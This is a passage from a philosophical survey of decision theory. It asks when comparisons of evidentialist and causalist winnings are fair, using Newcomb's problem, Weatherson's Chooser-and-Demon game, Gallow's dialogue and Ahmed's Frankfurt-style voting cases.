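This is U(A), the quantity a causalist maximises, so no evidentialist can do better than her on average. A case in which causalists do worse despite equal opportunities must therefore break one of these assumptions. It might involve a series of choices, as Wells's own game does, or a choice like Casey's bet on the baseball, where her beliefs about the circumstances change as she decides. Or it might use a different standard of equal opportunity, such as the one-boxer's test in Gallow's dialogue.

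## What makes a comparison of winnings fair

Wells and Ahmed disagree about whether Eva and Casey have equal opportunities in Newcomb Coin Toss. The answer depends on what has to be equal. One difficulty is how to treat a choice an agent knows she will make but hasn't made yet.

### Choices the agent can foresee

Wells blames EDT both for Eva's future purchase of the box and for the fee she pays to prevent it. Ahmed instead treats her expectation that she will buy the box as part of the situation in which she decides whether to pay.

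Wells's definition of a circumstance, which comes from Lewis, gives Ahmed some support. On this definition, a circumstance specifies how the things an agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. When Eva decides whether to pay the fee, she cannot control what she would do after seeing the light. Whichever way the coin landed, looking will leave her $3,000 worse off than it leaves Casey, because she will buy the box and Casey won't. So the same act has different consequences for the two players, even though the coin is fair.

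Wells could again reply that the difference comes from EDT, which would lead Eva to buy the box. If a theory's later advice always counted as part of the agent's circumstances, nobody could blame the theory for the money its followers spend to avoid that advice.

Weatherson objects instead that Ahmed's defence of EDT undermines the evidentialists' own argument. In Newcomb's problem, the causalist believes that the opaque box is empty and the evidentialist believes that it is full. If differences in what people expect themselves to do make a comparison unfair, the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument fails in the case evidentialists designed it for.

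An evidentialist can reply that the two differences are not alike. The table shows how Eva and Casey value their options when each is sure what she will do and the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 90% of the time.

| Decision | Eva's values | Casey's values |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, evidential values | One-boxing $900,000; two-boxing $101,000 | One-boxing $900,000; two-boxing $101,000 |
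| Newcomb's problem, causal values | One-boxing $900,000; two-boxing $901,000 | One-boxing $100,000; two-boxing $101,000 |
| First stage of Newcomb Coin Toss, evidential or causal values | Paying −$1,000; looking −$2,000 | Paying −$1,000; looking +$1,000 |

In Newcomb's problem, Eva and Casey agree that the box is probably full if they one-box and probably empty if they two-box. They disagree only about which they will do, and this doesn't affect the evidential values. In Newcomb Coin Toss, they disagree about what will happen if they look, so even the evidential values differ. An evidentialist can therefore call Wells's comparison unfair and still defend her own.

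This reply works only if evidential values are the right measure of each agent's options. Eva's options differ from Casey's in causal value in both games, so a causalist could conclude that neither comparison is fair.

### A game in which nobody looks ahead

Weatherson also describes a game in which the agent makes only one choice and so has no later choices to foresee. Its players are Chooser and Demon, and its payoffs are in units of value rather than dollars.

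1. Demon predicts Chooser's strategy, meaning what she will do if a fair coin lands heads and what she will do if it lands tails. Demon is almost never wrong.
2. The coin lands, and only Chooser sees the result.
3. Chooser announces Up or Down.
4. Demon guesses how the coin landed. If Chooser's announcement is a surprise, or if Demon expected the same one on heads and tails, Demon tosses another coin to decide what to guess.

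Chooser's payoffs are:

| Coin | Chooser's choice | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

On heads, Chooser should go Up whatever her theory, because Up pays at least 40 and Down pays nothing. Demon knows this. On tails, her average payoff depends on what Demon expected her to do on tails:

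| Choice on tails | Demon expected Up | Demon expected Down |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 34 | 40 |
| Down | 22 | 44 |

If Demon expected Up, Demon guesses at random, so Chooser wins the average of 40 and 28 by going Up and the average of 0 and 44 by going Down. If Demon expected Down, Demon guesses heads after an announcement of Up, which pays Chooser 40, and tails after an announcement of Down, which pays her 44.

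An evidentialist assumes that Demon has foreseen her choice, so she compares 34 for Up with 44 for Down and goes Down. Gallow defends a causal theory that compares how much each option gains over the other when the predictor has foreseen it. Up gains 12 over Down if Demon expected Up (34 against 22), while Down gains only 4 over Up if Demon expected Down (44 against 40). So a follower of Gallow's theory goes Up on tails as well as heads, and Demon always has to guess at random.

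| Theory | Average on heads | Average on tails | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | 40 (Up) | 44 (Down) | 42 |
| Gallow's theory | 220 (Up) | 34 (Up) | 127 |

Not every causalist would do this well. According to Weatherson, CDT is now a family of theories that agree about Newcomb's problem but not about this game. Some recommend Down, as EDT does, and others allow either choice. On the formula for U that Casey uses, Up is better on tails only if Chooser thinks it more than 25% likely that Demon expected Up. A causalist who starts out confident that she will go Down can therefore stick with Down and average 42. Wells's game doesn't have this limitation, because every causal theory recommends taking the box for free.

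Weatherson argues that Ahmed's complaint about Wells can't apply here. Whatever theory Chooser follows, once she sees tails she believes that she would have gone Up on heads and that Demon knew this. Her beliefs about what she is about to do may depend on her theory, but one-boxers and two-boxers also differ in this way in Newcomb's problem.

An evidentialist can still answer by looking at heads and tails separately. The theories disagree only on tails, where she averages 44 and the follower of Gallow's theory averages 34. Both go Up on heads, so the gap there cannot be due to a better choice on heads. She is poorer overall because her plan to go Down on tails lets Demon infer heads whenever she goes Up, which leaves her no chance of the 400. But if she says she was poorer on heads because the 400 was never available to her, she is using the opportunity defence, which she refuses to accept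 from two-boxers.

The size of the largest prize also determines which theory comes out ahead. If x replaces the 400, a follower of Gallow's theory averages:

(40 + x + 40 + 28) / 4 = (108 + x) / 4

This is 127 when x is 400, 42 when x is 60, and 39.5 when x is 50. The evidentialist averages 42 whatever x is, because Demon always guesses correctly when she goes Up on heads. So evidentialists are richer on average whenever x is below 60. But neither theory's advice changes as long as x is above zero, because Up is still better on heads and x doesn't affect the choice on tails.

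Weatherson objects to the argument from riches itself, which is in effect about which theory it would have been best to adopt before the game began. On both EDT and Gallow's theory, Chooser should consider only what can happen now that the coin has landed. It is therefore odd for a defender of either theory to appeal to money that depends on what Chooser would have done if the coin had landed the other way. Weatherson does not conclude that EDT is false or that Gallow's theory is true.

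Isaacs and Levinstein's case against EDT, Torture, doesn't depend on a foreseen change of mind. They think that paying to avoid information may be a problem for EDT, but that what EDT recommends in Torture is a worse one. John's captors toss a coin to decide whether to free him or torture him. In each of two rounds, a light flashes red with a probability of 90% if he faces torture and 10% if he doesn't. When he sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure that any later flash is red too. His captors erase his memory between rounds. If he is someone who pays, a red flash is weaker evidence of torture, because he may have caused it himself by paying earlier. In a version where each flash is also bright or dim, the probability of torture after a red flash is about 87% for people who pay and 90% for people who don't. EDT therefore tells John to pay, although paying has no effect on whether he is tortured.

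Payers and non-payers are tortured equally often, and the payers have also lost money. Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that the argument from riches counts against EDT here. An evidentialist could say that payers do better among those who have just seen a red flash. This defence is much less attractive than it was in the baseball case, because payers improve their average only by making red flashes more common.

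### When two people face the same choice

Schwarz, discussing Ahmed's 2014 book, argues that comparisons of winnings matter only between people who face the same choice, and that the two sides disagree about when people do. Ahmed's criterion is that they have the same information when they choose, whereas Schwarz requires all the relevant facts outside their control to be the same.

Suppose that 100 people one-box and 100 two-box, and the predictor correctly predicts 90 of each. All 200 have the same information, so by Ahmed's criterion they face the same choice, and one-boxers do far better on average. By Schwarz's criterion, people with a full box face a different choice from people with an empty box, and two-boxers do better in both cases. With a full box, 90 one-boxers get $1,000,000 each and ten two-boxers get $1,001,000 each. With an empty box, ten one-boxers get nothing and 90 two-boxers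 get $1,000 each.

Ahmed objects that nobody can justify giving this second comparison special weight without begging the question. Schwarz agrees, but thinks Ahmed has no neutral justification for his own criterion either. Followers of functional decision theory also lack one. Their theory tells agents to one-box even when both boxes are transparent and they can see the million. Agents who follow it usually find a million, while causalists and evidentialists usually find the first box empty. By a criterion that ignores what people can see in the boxes, functional decision theory does better than both rivals. Schwarz concludes that arguments from riches always beg the question in disputes between decision theories.

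Terence Horgan, an opponent of CDT, agreed with Lewis that the dispute over Newcomb's problem had reached a stalemate. Some philosophers explain the stalemate by starting from a rule that both sides might accept: a comparison is fair only if people's circumstances are alike except in what they choose and what their choice makes a difference to. An evidentialist can say that one-boxing makes a difference to the contents of the opaque box because it is evidence that the box is full, while a causalist will say that it makes no difference because it has no effect on the box. The comparison between one-boxers and two-boxers is fair only on the evidentialist's reading, and anyone who accepts that reading has already rejected CDT.

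Hare and Hedden tried to break the deadlock with a problem about three crates, which a perfect predictor has filled according to which one the agent will take. People who take crate A average $1,000,000, while people who take crate C get nothing. Causalist reasoning rules out A, then B, and leaves only C. Anyone who takes C faces three empty crates, so even by the causalist's standard C was no better than the alternatives. Hare and Hedden see this as an advance on Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing does better by that standard. But C was no worse than the alternatives either, so their argument still counts against CDT only by the evidentialist's standard.

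What lies outside an agent's control may also depend on how the predictor works. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that a moderately accurate predictor could rely on ordinary statistical patterns, and that people facing one should take both boxes. But Neal thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating the person's thoughts. If the simulation would be conscious, as functionalists about the mind hold, someone facing the boxes could not tell whether she was the real person or the simulated one. CDT would then recommend one-boxing, according to Neal. Schwarz's criterion would also no longer clearly favour two-boxers, because the agent's choice might causally affect what is in the box.

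Gallow's dialogue raises a further difficulty for anyone who wants to equalise opportunities. In one game, players choose between a black and a white door. A predictor that is right 80% of the time has left $100 behind the door it does not expect the player to open. Someone who always opens the black door finds the money 20% of the time and averages $20. To equalise opportunities, the two-boxer in the dialogue asks how another player would have done with the money in the same places. Always opening the white door would have averaged $80, so this test makes opening the black door look irrational, but it also makes opening the white door look irrational for the same reason.

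The one-boxer points out that if the money is behind the white door in 80% of a series of games, the predictor is usually wrong about a player who always opens that door. The test then compares a predictable person with an unpredictable one, which is hardly fair. Newcomb Coin Toss avoids this problem because the coin distributes the checks, and the predictor can be equally reliable about buyers and takers. But the door game shows that we can't always equalise opportunities while keeping the predictor equally reliable about everyone.

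Gallow's two-boxer eventually stops trying to equalise opportunities and instead measures success by comparing what an agent won with what she would have won from the alternative in the same series of games. By this measure, two-boxing gains $1,000, one-boxing loses $1,000, and each door loses $60, so either door is permissible. This is the theory that does so well in Weatherson's game.

It has a drawback, which another of Gallow's games illustrates. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor expected the player to take Y, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, people who take X average $10, which is $10 less than they would have got from Y. People who take Y get $20, which is $70 less than the average they would have got from X. The two-boxer therefore recommends X, because people who take it forgo less money, and accepts that rational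 people will sometimes end up poorer. The one-boxer finds this silly and objects again that the two-boxer's choice leaves people with less money.

### Whether two-boxers could have had the million

The opportunity defence assumes that a two-boxer with an empty box had no opportunity to get the million. In his article on Frankfurt cases, Ahmed argues that this assumption conflicts with a popular view about free will. Harry Frankfurt devised these cases to show that someone can be morally responsible for an act he could not have avoided.

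In Ahmed's first case, Jones votes in the 2008 US presidential election by pressing M for McCain or O for Obama. Black has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain to detect a pattern of activity that must occur shortly before anyone chooses M. If the pattern appears, Black will make Jones choose O instead. It never appears, so Black does nothing, and Jones votes for Obama of his own accord. Many people would say that Jones nevertheless had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

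Ahmed then changes what Black can control. If the chip only monitors Jones, he has an opportunity to press M. In the next case, Black can't interfere with Jones, but if the pattern appears, Black will reprogram the voting machine so that either button records a vote for Obama. Jones can still press M, but he has no opportunity to record a vote for McCain.

In the final case, the machine pays out money instead of recording votes. Pressing O always pays $1,000. If the chip detects the pattern, Black reprograms the machine to pay an extra $1,000,000 whichever button Jones presses. Jones knows all this.

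| | Black detects the pattern | Black does not detect the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Press M | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Press O | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs in Newcomb's problem, with M as one-boxing and O as two-boxing. Jones presses O without the pattern ever appearing, and gets $1,000. Ahmed argues that he can't blame a lack of opportunity:

1. Jones had an opportunity to press M.
2. Jones had no opportunity to press M without getting $1,000,000.
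3. Therefore Jones had an opportunity to get $1,000,000.

The first premise holds because Black does nothing to stop Jones pressing M. The second holds because Black stands ready to alter the machine whenever the pattern appears, which is also why Jones had no opportunity to record a vote for McCain. Ahmed concludes that if Black deprives Jones of the opportunity to vote for McCain in the first case, the opportunity defence fails in the final one. He does not argue that Black does deprive Jones of that opportunity.

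A causalist can object that an agent's opportunities depend on what would have happened if he had chosen differently, with everything his choice doesn't affect held fixed. When Jones pressed O, the chip had detected nothing, so if he had pressed M instead, he would have got nothing. He therefore had an opportunity to press M without getting the million, and the second premise is false.

Ahmed concedes this, but replies that the same is then true of the vote. The chip had detected nothing there either, so if Jones had chosen McCain, Black would not have intervened. In this sense of opportunity, Jones could have voted for McCain, and Ahmed's conditional still holds. A causalist can therefore keep the opportunity defence by denying that Black takes away Jones's opportunity to vote for McCain. This is a small concession for anyone who already doubts what philosophers say about Frankfurt cases.

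Ahmed also asks whether lacking an opportunity in the causalist's sense is a good excuse. Suppose Black waits until Jones has decided how to vote, and steps in only if Jones has chosen McCain. Jones then has no opportunity to vote for McCain, even in the causalist's sense, but he still seems responsible if he votes for Obama wholeheartedly. Ahmed admits that this is only a sketch of an argument, partly because Jones doesn't know about Black, whereas a two-boxer may know that the million is out of reach.

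His other example comes from William MacAskill. The opaque box contains either nothing or a wish that would save a million terminally ill children, and the transparent box contains a stick of gum. Ahmed is inclined to think one should take only the opaque box, and that it is reasonable to blame anyone who takes both. A causalist can reply that if the opaque box was empty, leaving the gum behind would not have saved any children.
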